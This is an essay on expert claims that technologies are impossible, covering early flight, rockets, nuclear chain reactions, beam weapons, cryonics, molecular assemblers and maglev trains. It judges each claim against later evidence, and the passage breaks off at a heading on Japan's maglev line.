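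Popular lists often pair Newcomb with the physicist Lord Kelvin, who supposedly said that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. That sentence has no known source in Kelvin's writings. According to the University of Houston, he did write to B. F. S. Baden-Powell in December 1896, declining to join the Aeronautical Society and saying he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He cited no physical law and gave no calculation, so the letter is evidence of his opinion but contains no argument to check.

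Even an insider could be badly wrong. Wilbur Wright told a French audience in 1908 that he had said to his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. The essay *Failures in technology forecasting?* points out that this is a private remark recalled years later and may have been an outburst of frustration. The brothers had good reason to be frustrated, since their 1901 glider had produced far less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they tested about 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel and found that the standard air pressure figure used in the lift equation was much too high. Better measurements then let them design wings that worked.

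### Bickerton on rockets

In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a retired chemistry professor, compared energies to argue that shooting something at the Moon was basically impossible. An object needs a speed of about 7 miles per second to escape the Earth, and he calculated that a gram moving that fast has energy equivalent to 15,180 calories. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he considered, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram, so even with nothing else to carry, it would have only a tenth of the energy it needed to escape.

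Both figures are about right. The mistake was to assume that the fuel has to escape too. A rocket burns its fuel along the way and leaves it behind as exhaust, so many grams of fuel can supply the energy for one gram of payload. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the relevant formula, the rocket equation, in 1903:

Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

The gain in speed, Δ*v*, depends on the exhaust speed *u* and the ratio of the rocket's starting mass *m*₀ to its final mass *m*₁. If all of nitroglycerine's energy went into the exhaust, the gas would leave at about 3.5 kilometers per second. Reaching the escape speed of 11.2 kilometers per second would then take a mass ratio of about 24, ignoring gravity and air resistance. For each kilogram that escaped, the rocket would burn about 23 kilograms of fuel, releasing about 140 megajoules. The escaping kilogram would carry away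 63 megajoules and the rest would go into the exhaust, so the flight would not violate conservation of energy.

Real rockets need a higher ratio, partly because they have to lift their tanks and engines. The Saturn V weighed about 3,000 tons at launch and sent about 45 tons toward the Moon. No chemical fuel has ever met Bickerton's requirement of 15,180 calories per gram. Even hydrogen burned with oxygen releases only about a fifth of that. The Soviet probe Luna 1 still reached escape speed in 1959.

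### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Bickerton's most famous student was Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine".

He had good evidence. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had fired protons at lithium in Rutherford's laboratory. A proton that entered a lithium nucleus with half a million electronvolts of energy released about 17 million. But the nucleus is a tiny target that repels protons, so only about one in a hundred million caused a reaction. The rest lost their energy to electrons in the metal. The experimenters therefore put in about 50 trillion electronvolts for every 17 million released, roughly three million times as much.

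Rutherford was right that this was a hopeless way to produce power, and no power station works by firing protons at lithium. But his calculation assumed that every reaction needs its own particle from an accelerator. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in the same laboratory in 1932, offered a way around this. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If a nucleus that absorbs one neutron releases two, those two can set off two more reactions, and the number can keep doubling. After about 80 doublings, a single neutron supplied by the experimenter has led to as many reactions as there are atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

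The physicist Leo Szilard thought of this chain reaction after reading Rutherford's remark in a newspaper. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, dates the idea to the next morning, though he notes that historians dispute the timing and how much of the problem Szilard had solved. Ord also says that Rutherford's confidence annoyed Szilard and inspired him to look for a way to do what was supposedly impossible.

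Szilard still did not know which element would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for uranium fission only in December 1938. Four years later Enrico Fermi, who had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939, ran the first reactor. In 1933 Rutherford could have correctly said that no one knew of a reaction that would sustain itself, which is a weaker claim than "moonshine".

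### The 1987 study of beam weapons

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defense that could destroy ballistic missiles in flight, and many people expected it to rely heavily on lasers and particle beams. The American Physical Society, the main professional body of US physicists, asked a group that included scientists from weapons laboratories to assess the technology. In its report, *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and colleagues, 1987), the group compared what each type of beam had achieved with what missile defense would require.

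| Type of beam | Achieved | Required | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser (hydrogen or deuterium fluoride) | over 200 kilowatts | at least 20 megawatts | 100 times |
| Chemical laser (iodine) | 5 kilowatts | at least 500 megawatts | 100,000 times |
| Excimer laser (ultraviolet pulses from an excited gas) | 10 kilojoules per pulse | 100 megajoules | 10,000 times |
| Free-electron laser (light from electrons in a magnetic field) | 1 megawatt peak | 100,000 to 1 million megawatts peak | 100,000 to 1 million times |
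| Neutral particle beam | about 1 milliamp at high energy | over 100 milliamps | 100 times |
| Electron beam guided by a laser | 95 meters | over 1,000 kilometers | over 10,000 times |

Aiming and focusing were also far short of what was needed. Engineers correct a beam for air turbulence by bending a mirror with small motors called actuators. Experiments had used fewer than 100 actuators, but a weapon would need more than 10,000. All these improvements would have to work together in one system that could also survive an attack and cope with decoys.

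Bloembergen and his colleagues said there was too little information to tell whether beam weapons were possible, and that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to make an informed decision. Avizonis told a newspaper that no basic science ruled the weapons out.

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the government office in charge of the program, collected the objections in *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987). Lowell Wood and Gregory Canavan, physicists from the Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories, said the study contained errors by factors of 10 to 100, all of which made defense look harder than it was. For example, when they put the study's numbers for the excimer laser into the study's own formulas, they got a required power of 6 megawatts instead of 1,000.

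The two sides disagreed about chemical lasers partly because they were measuring different things. Wood and Canavan cited a laser that had already reached several megawatts, which would cut the shortfall from a factor of 100 to less than 10. But they conceded that no single device had combined the necessary power, efficiency and beam quality. The study's figure of 200 kilowatts was for a beam of acceptable quality, which matters because a poor beam spreads out before it reaches a distant missile.

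Whatever the merits of the individual corrections, Wood and Canavan were wrong to think the chances "quite reasonable" for an effective missile defense within a decade at moderate cost. Nearly forty years later, no country has a beam weapon that can protect it from ballistic missiles. The society's governing council had said an effective defense was likely to be "decades, if ever" away, and so far it has been right.

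The closest approach came in February 2010, when a megawatt-class iodine laser aboard a Boeing 747 destroyed a ballistic missile soon after launch. That laser was at least 200 times as powerful as the iodine laser of 1987. But Defense Secretary Robert Gates had already said that the aircraft would need a laser 20 to 30 times stronger to fire from a useful distance, and the Pentagon soon ended the program. Sayler and Feickert (2022), in *Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons*, report that, according to some experts, billions of dollars were spent on beam programs that never matured. The first operational US beam weapon went to sea in 2014.

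Today's lasers are mostly electric and have easier targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that around 150 kilowatts is feasible, with 500 kilowatts planned by 2030. It says that 1 megawatt could stop ballistic missiles, though analysts disagree on the power needed. The US Navy has a 60-kilowatt laser on a destroyer and the Army has a 300-kilowatt prototype, according to Laser Wars' *US Military Awards Joint Laser Weapon System Contracts*. In December 2026, INSS's *A Breakthrough for Air Defense?* relayed a report that a Ukrainian laser had shot down a jet-powered drone.

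The United States has also revived the plan for a national missile shield, under the name Golden Dome. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*). Lasers have a smaller role, and Laser Wars' *The US Military Officially Wants Laser Weapons For Its 'Golden Dome'* describes a ground-based system for use against cruise missiles.

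Supporters of laser weapons remain confident. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told senators in May 2026 that the science "is largely done", according to Keller's *The US military wants to showcase battle-ready laser weapons by 2028* (2026). The chairman of Rafael, an Israeli arms maker, expects its laser to be able to stop ballistic missiles in the coming years, according to Aviation Week's *Rafael Sees Lasers Downing Ballistic Missiles, Eyes Golden Dome*. Both men have an interest in saying so. Even if they are right, the 1987 study will not have been wrong, because it measured how far the technology had to go and never claimed that the goal was impossible. It also examined all the leading candidates, so a breakthrough in one design would not have been a surprise, as the gasoline engine was to Newcomb.

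### Bounds that have held

A simple energy calculation was enough to rule out long flights with the Bell Rocket Belt, a 1960s backpack that lifted its wearer on jets of steam and oxygen for up to 21 seconds. To hover, a rocket must push gas downward with a force equal to its own weight. For a pilot and pack of 130 kilograms, with gas leaving at about 1.3 kilometers per second, the jets carry off about 830 kilowatts. Half an hour of flight would take about 1,500 megajoules. Each kilogram of exhaust carries about 0.85 megajoules, so the pilot would need nearly 1.8 tons of fuel. Evans gets a similar figure, almost two tons, from the belt's fuel consumption of nearly a liter per second, and says that people knew this in 1962.

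The true requirement is far higher, because the rocket must also hold up its unburned fuel. According to the rocket equation, hovering for half an hour would take a starting mass about 800,000 times the final mass. Hydrogen and oxygen would reduce the ratio to about 55, which is still far too high for a backpack. This limit applies to any rocket that burns chemical fuel, but not to jetpacks with small jet engines, which take in air instead of carrying all the mass they expel. Those have flown for several minutes.

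Newcomb did get one such bound right. He called it futile to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin shell, because no known substance could resist the pressure. To float, the shell must weigh less than the air it displaces, so the walls of an aluminum sphere could be no thicker than about 1/6,600 of its radius. A shell that thin would buckle at about a fiftieth of atmospheric pressure. A larger sphere would do no better, because the maximum wall thickness is proportional to the radius. Even a diamond shell would buckle at about a fifth of atmospheric pressure. Engineers have since proposed layered walls that might be stiff enough, so the bound may not cover every possible structure, but no such balloon has flown.

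The rocket equation has also come up in the debate over Golden Dome. In *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*, defensehub reports on a 2026 working paper in which David Wright argues that the lightweight interceptors proposed by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton could not carry enough propellant to reach missiles in the boost phase. If the calculation is right, it rules out light interceptors but not heavier ones. Stein and colleagues object more broadly that space-based interceptors would be expensive and that Russia or China could easily defeat them.

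### Clarke's rules

Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer whose forecasts Arb graded, used several of these cases in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) to explain why experts wrongly call things impossible. In a "failure of nerve", the skeptic has all the relevant facts but does not accept the conclusion they support. In a "failure of imagination", the skeptic reasons correctly from what is known, but a vital fact is still undiscovered.

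Clarke attributed Newcomb's and Bickerton's errors to a failure of nerve and Rutherford's to a failure of imagination. Newcomb fits well, since he knew how speed affects lift and had heard Bell's objection. "Nerve" seems the wrong word for Bickerton, who made a mistake that anyone with the rocket equation could have caught. Rutherford falls between the two categories, because fission was still unknown but Szilard conceived of the chain reaction using facts Rutherford also had. A reader judging a skeptic today can look for a failure of nerve by checking which designs the argument covers, but cannot check for a fact that no one has discovered.

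Clarke's first law states that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Kelvin was 72 when he wrote his letter, Newcomb 68 when his second article appeared, Bickerton 84 and Rutherford 62. But Clarke based his law on well-known failures, so selection bias affects it as much as it affects the lists of bad predictions. The first half of the law is also hard to refute, because a claim that something is possible sets no date by which it must happen.

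Newcomb's other verdicts count against the second half. Besides the vacuum balloon, he rejected a scheme to make rain with explosives, for which Congress had sent a party to Texas. He argued that rain requires a current of moist air from somewhere else, and that using dynamite to bring one in was like trying to raise the tide in New York Harbor by blowing up the water. The Texas experiments never showed that explosions could bring rain. Of these three ideas he dismissed in his late sixties, only the flying machine has worked.

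## Arguments that no one knows a way: cryonics and molecular assemblers

Many skeptics make the weaker claim that Rutherford could have defended in 1933. They say that nobody knows how to make a technology work, without claiming that it would break a law of nature.

The argument that no one knows a way is strong over short horizons, because people need time to find a method and more time to develop it. Suppose researchers have a 3 percent chance each year of finding a method, which then takes ten years to develop. A skeptic who says "not within five years" cannot be wrong. "Not within 20 years" has a 74 percent chance of being right, "not within 50 years" 30 percent, and "not within 100 years" 6 percent. In real cases nobody knows the yearly chance, and it could be zero if some undiscovered obstacle makes the technology impossible. The lack of a method today is therefore weak evidence about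 the distant future.

A skeptic who gives no date cannot be proved wrong by later events. "No one knows how to revive a frozen person" describes the present, so if someone finds a way in 2150, the statement was still true in 2026.

### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures once medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive and cure them. *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992) put that treatment in the late 21st or 22nd century. The main difficulty is the damage from cooling and rewarming, since tissue hardly changes during long storage at −196 °C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

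When tissue freezes, ice crystals tear the connections between cells. The salt left in the remaining liquid draws water out of the cells and shrinks them. Vitrification avoids ice by replacing much of the water with protective chemicals, such as dimethyl sulfoxide and ethylene glycol, and cooling the tissue fast enough for the liquid to harden into a glass before crystals can form. Rewarming has to be even faster. For the mixture used in rat kidneys, *Vitrification and nanowarming enable long-term organ cryopreservation and life-sustaining kidney transplantation* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2023) gives minimum rates of 2 °C per minute for cooling and about 50 °C per minute for warming.

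A stronger dose of the chemicals gives better protection against ice but is more toxic. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in thin slices of mouse brain in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*. A 65 percent solution prevented ice even during slow warming, but the slices then used less than half as much oxygen as untreated ones. Slices treated with a 59 percent solution used 78 percent as much oxygen as untreated ones, but the researchers had to warm them quickly. Uneven warming can also crack the glass in anything large. Sharma, Rao and colleagues (2021) report in *Vitrification and Nanowarming of Kidneys* that ordinary warming from the surface fails for anything of 3 milliliters (less than a teaspoon) or more.

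The Society for Cryobiology, whose members study the effects of cold on living things, long avoided association with cryonics. Cryonics Archive's *Cold War* reprints a 1982 by-law that let the board expel members for promoting the freezing of dead people "in anticipation of their reanimation", on the grounds that the practice might breach the Society's ethical and scientific standards or misrepresent the science. The Society dropped the by-law in December 2017 and issued a position statement the next year. In an older policy statement, which the blogger ciphergoth (2010) reproduces in *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics*, the Society called the treatment of one's remains a personal choice. It added that the knowledge needed to revive a whole mammal after frozen storage did not exist and could come only from sustained research.

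That was true and still is, but it describes only present knowledge. Cryonicists reply that nobody needs to know today how to revive a patient. They think revival depends on whether the brain's structure survives well enough for later technology to repair it. Biostasis' *Scientists' Open Letter on Cryonics* describes the aim as preserving people, and especially their brains, with the best technology available. Cryonics Archive's *Scientists' Cryonics FAQ* argues that cryonics contradicts no established science, so the burden of proof lies with those who say it cannot work. At most, this shows that cryonics might be possible, and its odds could still be very poor. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen claims little more in *The case for cryonics* (2015), which defends only a "small, yet non-negligible" chance that it is feasible.

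Scientists can already test part of the cryonicists' reply by checking under a microscope whether the connections between neurons have survived. Studies cited by German and colleagues found that ordinary freezing destroys many of them, which makes revival less likely for anyone stored without vitrification. No one yet knows how much damage future technology could repair.

### What has come back from the cold

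"Cryonics won't work" is too broad to score, but it contains narrower claims that experiments can settle.

| Can researchers recover… | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single cells? | Yes |
| Adult brain tissue? | Yes, in thin slices of mouse brain, for some hours |
| A whole organ that works after transplant? | Yes in rats, but not yet at human size |
| A person? | No, nor any other whole mammal |

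Biologists have been recovering frozen cells since 1949, when they used glycerol to preserve fowl sperm. Neurons are harder to preserve, but *High Fidelity Cryopreservation and Recovery of Primary Rodent Cortical Neurons* reports that 47 percent of cells from the hippocampus of mouse embryos were alive after thawing, about half the yield from fresh tissue.

Han and colleagues made the breakthrough for whole organs with rat kidneys. They filled the kidneys' blood vessels with iron oxide nanoparticles, vitrified the kidneys and stored them at −150 °C for 1 to 100 days. They then put the kidneys in a coil whose magnetic field heated the particles, warming each kidney evenly from within at 72 °C per minute. Surgeons replaced both kidneys in each of five rats with one rewarmed kidney, and all five rats survived the 30-day study. The transplanted kidneys worked poorly at first, but a standard blood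 measure of kidney function was back in the normal range by day 23. The laboratory's earlier attempts had failed mainly because the protective chemicals were too toxic, and it succeeded after switching to a less toxic mixture.

Surgeons usually keep donor kidneys on ice for less than 24 hours, so storage for months would be a large gain. In *Vitrification and Nanowarming. Is this the Future of Kidney Transplantation*, Hosgood and Nicholson (2023) called the result a significant step toward organ banks. But a human kidney is roughly a hundred times heavier than a rat's, and a larger organ needs far more nanoparticles. *Scalable Purification of Iron Oxide Nanoparticles for Organ Cryopreservation and Transplantation* describes a faster way to purify them, which the researchers again tested on rats.

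Until 2026 nobody had fully restored electrical activity in adult mammalian brain tissue after storage at such temperatures. German and colleagues did it with slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, each about a third of a millimeter thick. They kept the slices as glass for up to a week. After rewarming, the neurons fired and passed signals to one another. They could still strengthen their connections after a burst of stimulation, a change that neuroscientists regard as a basis of learning. About an hour after the burst, the response was 38 percent stronger than before in the stored slices and 58 percent stronger in fresh ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

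Whole mouse brains were much harder to preserve. When the researchers gradually raised the dose of chemicals pumped through the blood vessels, water left the brain faster than the chemicals entered, and the brain shrank to less than half its normal mass. Alternating the full-strength solution with a chemical-free fluid kept about 70 percent of the mass, but only one attempt in three produced usable tissue. The researchers left the failures out of their measurements and acknowledge that selection bias may make the results look better than they are. They also sliced the brains to test them, so nobody has seen a whole brain resume its activity. Later in 2026, *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reported nearly normal activity in small lab-grown clumps of human brain tissue after vitrification.

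These results support the cryonicists' premise that brain function can restart from structure alone, since all molecular movement had stopped in the glass. They give much less support to cryonics as companies practice it. German and colleagues note that their experiments did not reproduce the changes that occur in the body around the time of death. A human brain is also almost 3,000 times heavier than a mouse's. Skeptics were right for decades that no one knew how to restore adult brain tissue, though any who said that no one ever would had been shown to be wrong by March 2026.

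Repairing a damaged brain would probably require machines that can work on individual molecules. Moen's case for cryonics relies partly on future nanorobots, which nobody knows how to build.

### Drexler, Smalley and the fingers

The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea of such machines, which he called assemblers, in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. An assembler would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded as planned, and it could build almost anything, including more assemblers. This copying would be essential, because a single assembler placing a billion atoms per second would need about 1.6 million years to build one gram of carbon.

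The best-known skeptic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a soccer-ball-shaped carbon molecule. He had started as an admirer of Drexler, whose books he gave to his university's board of governors, according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*. In a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, Smalley described two obstacles but thought that an assembler's finger could do the job if it had a catalyst or enzyme at its tip. He said there was no sensible way of telling how long it would take. The subtitle of his September 2001 article in Scientific American, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, gives the simple answer to that question as "never".

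Finney (2001) quotes Smalley's argument at length in the mailing-list post *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. A chemical bond depends on all the atoms near it, so Smalley thought an assembler would need a separate manipulator to control each one. The manipulators are themselves made of atoms, so they would not fit in the space where the reaction takes place, which is about a nanometer wide. This was the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the manipulator carrying it, which often could not release it in the right place. Smalley called both problems fundamental and unavoidable, so he was claiming that the laws of nature rule out such an assembler, a stronger claim than that no one knows how to build one.

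Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. He said that he had never proposed such fingers, and that an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do. (A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins.) The other atoms would need no fingers because their existing bonds would hold them. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduces the full exchange of four letters.

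Smalley then changed his argument. If assemblers worked like enzymes, he wrote, they would need water, and nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. If they worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would let molecules meet only where the machine put them, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could choose a different reaction. Smalley replied in his last letter that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

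Smalley and Drexler's quarrel was partly about danger. Smalley complained that Drexler's circle had frightened children with stories of self-copying robots. He doubted the danger because he thought such robots could not exist, and he tried to calm the children by telling them so.

Freitas and Merkle (2004) gave the most detailed defense of Drexler in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They wrote that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. Researchers had already done this, they noted, with a scanning tunneling microscope, which can image and move single atoms with a very fine tip. They also pointed out that Smalley would have had to rule out every design to prove assemblers impossible. Their main example of a working assembler, the ribosome, helps their case less than they suggest. It proves that a molecular machine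 can build to a plan, which Smalley accepted, but it works in water and makes only proteins.

### The missed dates

Drexler's side did give dates. In 1986 Drexler expected assemblers within 30 years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*. In 1992 he told a US Senate committee that 15 years "would not be surprising" for large-scale applications, which is so vague that almost no outcome could prove it wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about AI, expected this kind of nanotechnology by 2010, and critics now cite that mistake as a reason to doubt his warnings.

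Freitas and Merkle suggested 2015 to 2019, on very thin evidence. It had taken 45 years to get from a hand-operated set of blocks that copied itself, in 1957, to an automatic machine that did so, in 2002. Freitas and Merkle added those 45 years to 1970 and 1974, when biologists had assembled living amoebas from parts of other amoebas.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the risks of molecular manufacturing, called the technology "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020", according to IEET's *Predicting the Future*. By 2008, the center had moved its dates back by about five years, according to IEET's *CRN at Five Years Old*. It took comfort that mainstream scientists, who had once said "never", were now saying "perhaps around 2030". *The slow road to digital matter*, on the blog Soft Machines, gives Ray Kurzweil's date as about 2025.

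All these dates except the mainstream scientists' 2030 have passed, and no one has built an assembler. The closest anyone has come is an experiment from May 2026. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface. According to Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026), the researchers arranged nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in an X. They also built short carbon chains by adding one pair to another. They worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero, using a laboratory microscope that cannot copy itself.

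### Was Smalley right?

Those who doubted the predicted dates were right. Smalley's "never" remains unresolved, but the 2026 experiment counts against most of his reasons. Cowie and colleagues did not need a finger for every nearby atom, and they also avoided the sticky fingers problem. Each carbon pair starts as part of a molecular tool, bonds to a prepared spot on the silicon, and stays there when the tool pulls away and breaks its own link to the pair. This is close to a scheme of Drexler's that was published with the letters in 2003. The method also doesn't depend on liquid water, which cannot exist at the experiment's temperature of 4 degrees above absolute zero. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said in 2004 that he knew of no scientist who would endorse Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry requires water.

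Smalley's remark about the "very, very short" list has held up much better. More than two decades later, researchers have shown only a few such reactions, far too few to build a machine. The remark was a sound reason to expect no assemblers by 2015 or 2020, but it could not support "never", because Smalley had no proof that the list would stay short.

It is harder to say why progress was so slow. One explanation is neglect. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found that academics paid the goal little explicit attention, and some of Drexler's supporters blame a hostile scientific establishment. The physicist Richard Jones, who writes Soft Machines, doubts this. He argues that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a career, and that American disputes did not constrain researchers in China. In 2005 Jones listed six practical problems that stood in the way of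 assemblers, and he has seen little progress on them since.

Jones also thinks Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. Cells build things in warm water, where molecules jostle one another, and they use that motion instead of suppressing it. The molecular technologies that have succeeded since 1986 mostly work similarly, including structures that assemble themselves from DNA and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. The notebook page *Nanotechnology* (1995), by a former believer in Drexler's vision who updated it in July 2026, says that even people inspired by Drexler ended up doing work closer to chemistry than to clockwork. The success of these technologies supports Smalley's instinct about where progress would come from, but it doesn't show that the dry, mechanical route can't work. The missed dates don't show that either, because so few people have worked on that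 route.

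## Arguments from cost: maglev, supersonic airliners and solar power

Engineers sometimes learn how to build a technology only to find that it costs more than people will pay. A skeptic who predicts this estimates what the newcomer will cost per unit of service, such as one passenger's trip or one kilowatt-hour of electricity. The skeptic then compares that with the cost of the established rival and projects both to the date when the newcomer is due. For a railway, the cost of a trip is

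*c* = (*K* + *R*)/*N*

where *K* is the yearly cost of the capital, *R* the yearly running cost and *N* the number of passengers a year. Errors in these estimates compound. If *K* and *R* come out 20 percent higher than planned and 20 percent fewer passengers turn up, each trip costs 50 percent more.

An argument from cost fails when the new technology's cost falls faster than the skeptic expected. It gets stronger when the competing technology also improves, as fast conventional trains did while engineers were developing maglev.

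### Why maglev needs its own track

A maglev (magnetic levitation) train floats over its track on magnetic force. In Germany's Transrapid, the train's underside wraps around the edges of a raised beam, and electromagnets below the beam pull the train up toward it. The pull strengthens as the gap narrows, so a control system must keep adjusting the current to hold the gap at about a centimeter. In Japan's system, superconducting magnets on the moving train induce currents in coils in the track's side walls, and the resulting forces lift the train about ten centimeters. The lift is too weak at low speed, so the train starts on rubber tires. In both systems, other coils along the track produce a magnetic field that travels forward and pulls the train with it.

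Maglev and ordinary trains cannot share track. A French high-speed train can run on new track through open country and on existing track into the city. A maglev line needs its own route all the way to the center, where land costs most, and passengers have to change trains to reach places off the line.

### Hamburg–Berlin

Europe's most serious attempt to build a long maglev line was a plan to link Hamburg and Berlin, about 290 kilometers apart. The German federal government's 1994 report to parliament, *Bericht über das Finanzierungskonzept der Magnetschwebebahnverbindung Berlin-Hamburg (TRANSRAPID)*, put the cost at 8.9 billion Deutsche marks (DM). The state would pay DM 5.6 billion for the track, and private companies would pay DM 3.3 billion for trains and other equipment. The report also listed what conventional trains could do.

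| Option | Investment | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade to 160 km/h, already under way | already committed | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Upgrade to 220 km/h, with tilting trains | DM 1.2 billion | 90 minutes |
| 100 km of new track, at 300 km/h | DM 2.6 billion | 82 minutes |
| Almost entirely new line, at 350 km/h | DM 5.4 billion | 61 minutes |
| Maglev | DM 8.9 billion | under an hour |

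The upgrade to 220 km/h would save 45 minutes at about DM 27 million per minute. Choosing maglev instead would save roughly another half hour for an extra DM 7.7 billion, or about DM 260 million per minute. The maglev cost includes trains, which the rail costs may not, but excluding trains from the maglev cost still leaves about DM 150 million per minute. In maglev's favor, the government noted that a separate line would relieve crowded city tracks, while faster conventional trains would crowd them further.

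The plan had little room for error. It forecast 14.5 million passengers a year, and the operator needed 12.2 million to pay the state everything it owed under the plan, or 14.1 million if construction cost 20 percent more. The government's consultants thought ridership could drop to 11 million if connections were poor or the railway competed hard. According to The Independent, even supporters admitted that DM 8.9 billion would not be enough, because the line would have to reach the center of Berlin.

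The Federal Court of Audit, which checks government spending, reviewed the project in January 1996. SIGNAL's *Anhörung zum Transrapid* (1996) reprints its summary. The auditors found that the ridership forecast relied on outdated assumptions and ignored the effect of higher fares. If the cities did not improve road access to the stations, ridership could fall to 9.2 million, too few to cover even the depreciation on the track. They also found that the government intended to protect the maglev from competition by forgoing a cheap upgrade of the existing railway that would have cut the trip to 1 hour 35 minutes.

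By 1997 the estimate had risen to DM 9.8 billion, the ridership forecast had fallen, and three large construction companies had withdrawn. Railway Gazette recommended upgrading the existing line to about 225 km/h. The government gave up the maglev in February 2000. In a 2003 Bundestag committee report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr, Bau- und Wohnungswesen*, the governing Social Democrats explained that costs had kept rising while expected revenue fell. Their Green partners added that the state and the companies had failed to agree on how to divide the risk fairly.

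The railway upgrade then went ahead. SIGNAL's *Endgültiges Aus für den Transrapid zwischen Berlin und Hamburg* (2000) put the cost of raising the speed to 230 km/h at about DM 700 million. Trains have made the trip in about an hour and a half since late 2004.

The critics' doubts about demand look weaker than their case about cost. Deutsche Bahn's *Korridor Berlin* (2022) gives 30,000 long-distance passengers a day on the line, or about 11 million a year. That is three-quarters of the 1994 forecast, reached later than planned, but well above the auditors' low figure. A faster train would presumably have attracted more people, though perhaps not at the fares a maglev needed.

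### The general case against maglev

*An Evaluation of Maglev Technology and Its Comparison With High Speed Rail* (Vuchic and Casello, 2002) made the fullest case against maglev. Vuchic and Casello, both transport engineers, accepted that maglev worked but objected that it cost about twice as much as high-speed rail in then-recent estimates, could not connect with existing networks and saved little time. They also accused promoters of comparing maglev's test speeds with high-speed rail's everyday speeds, even though a French train had reached 515 km/h in a test.

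They got some details wrong. They calculated that raising the top speed from 350 to 420 km/h would save about one minute over 100 kilometers, but their own assumptions about acceleration and braking give about two and a half. On a nonstop run from Hamburg to Berlin, it would save about eight minutes. They also expected Transrapid to use more energy, partly because urban trains with linear induction motors do, but Transrapid has a synchronous motor instead. Neither mistake affects their main objections, which were cost and compatibility.

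They were also sure, wrongly, that maglev's speed in regular service would be "substantially lower" than its test speed. Transrapid had reached about 450 km/h in tests, and when the 30-kilometer line from Shanghai to its airport opened, its trains carried passengers at up to 431 km/h. The line also showed that a high-speed maglev could run in daily service, which the leading critics had not denied.

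The Shanghai line's business results gave the critics more support. The line cost about 10 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion, and ends at a subway station several kilometers from the city center. Passengers filled only about a fifth of the seats in the early months, and the operator soon cut the fare by a third. China never built a planned extension to Hangzhou, and it opened a conventional high-speed railway to that city in 2010. In 2021 the maglev's top speed fell to 300 km/h, slower than China's fastest conventional trains.

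Germany planned shorter lines after Hamburg–Berlin. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia dropped one between Dortmund and Düsseldorf in 2003 for financial reasons, according to the Bundestag's research service. In Munich, a 37-kilometer line would have cut the trip to the airport from 40 minutes to 10, at an estimated cost of €1.85 billion. In a 2002 critique, the passenger association PRO BAHN had argued that including the cost of the track would raise the line's yearly cost from €32.5 million to at least €102.5 million, more than any realistic revenue. In the September 2007 press release *Transrapid*, PRO BAHN's spokesman called €1.85 billion a "political price" and said the real cost was clearly higher.

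Six months later the builders' own estimate reached €3.4 billion, proving the association right, and the government canceled the project, according to Railnews' *Germany scraps maglev airport link* (2008). DW's *End of the Line* (2008) reports that Hochtief, one of the builders, said it had played no part in the original estimate. Transrapid's makers replied in Infrasite's *Transrapid is the best solution in Munich* that conventional rail would have faced the same price rises. Higher concrete prices would affect both, but a plan that reuses existing track needs less concrete.

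### Japan's Chuo Shinkansen

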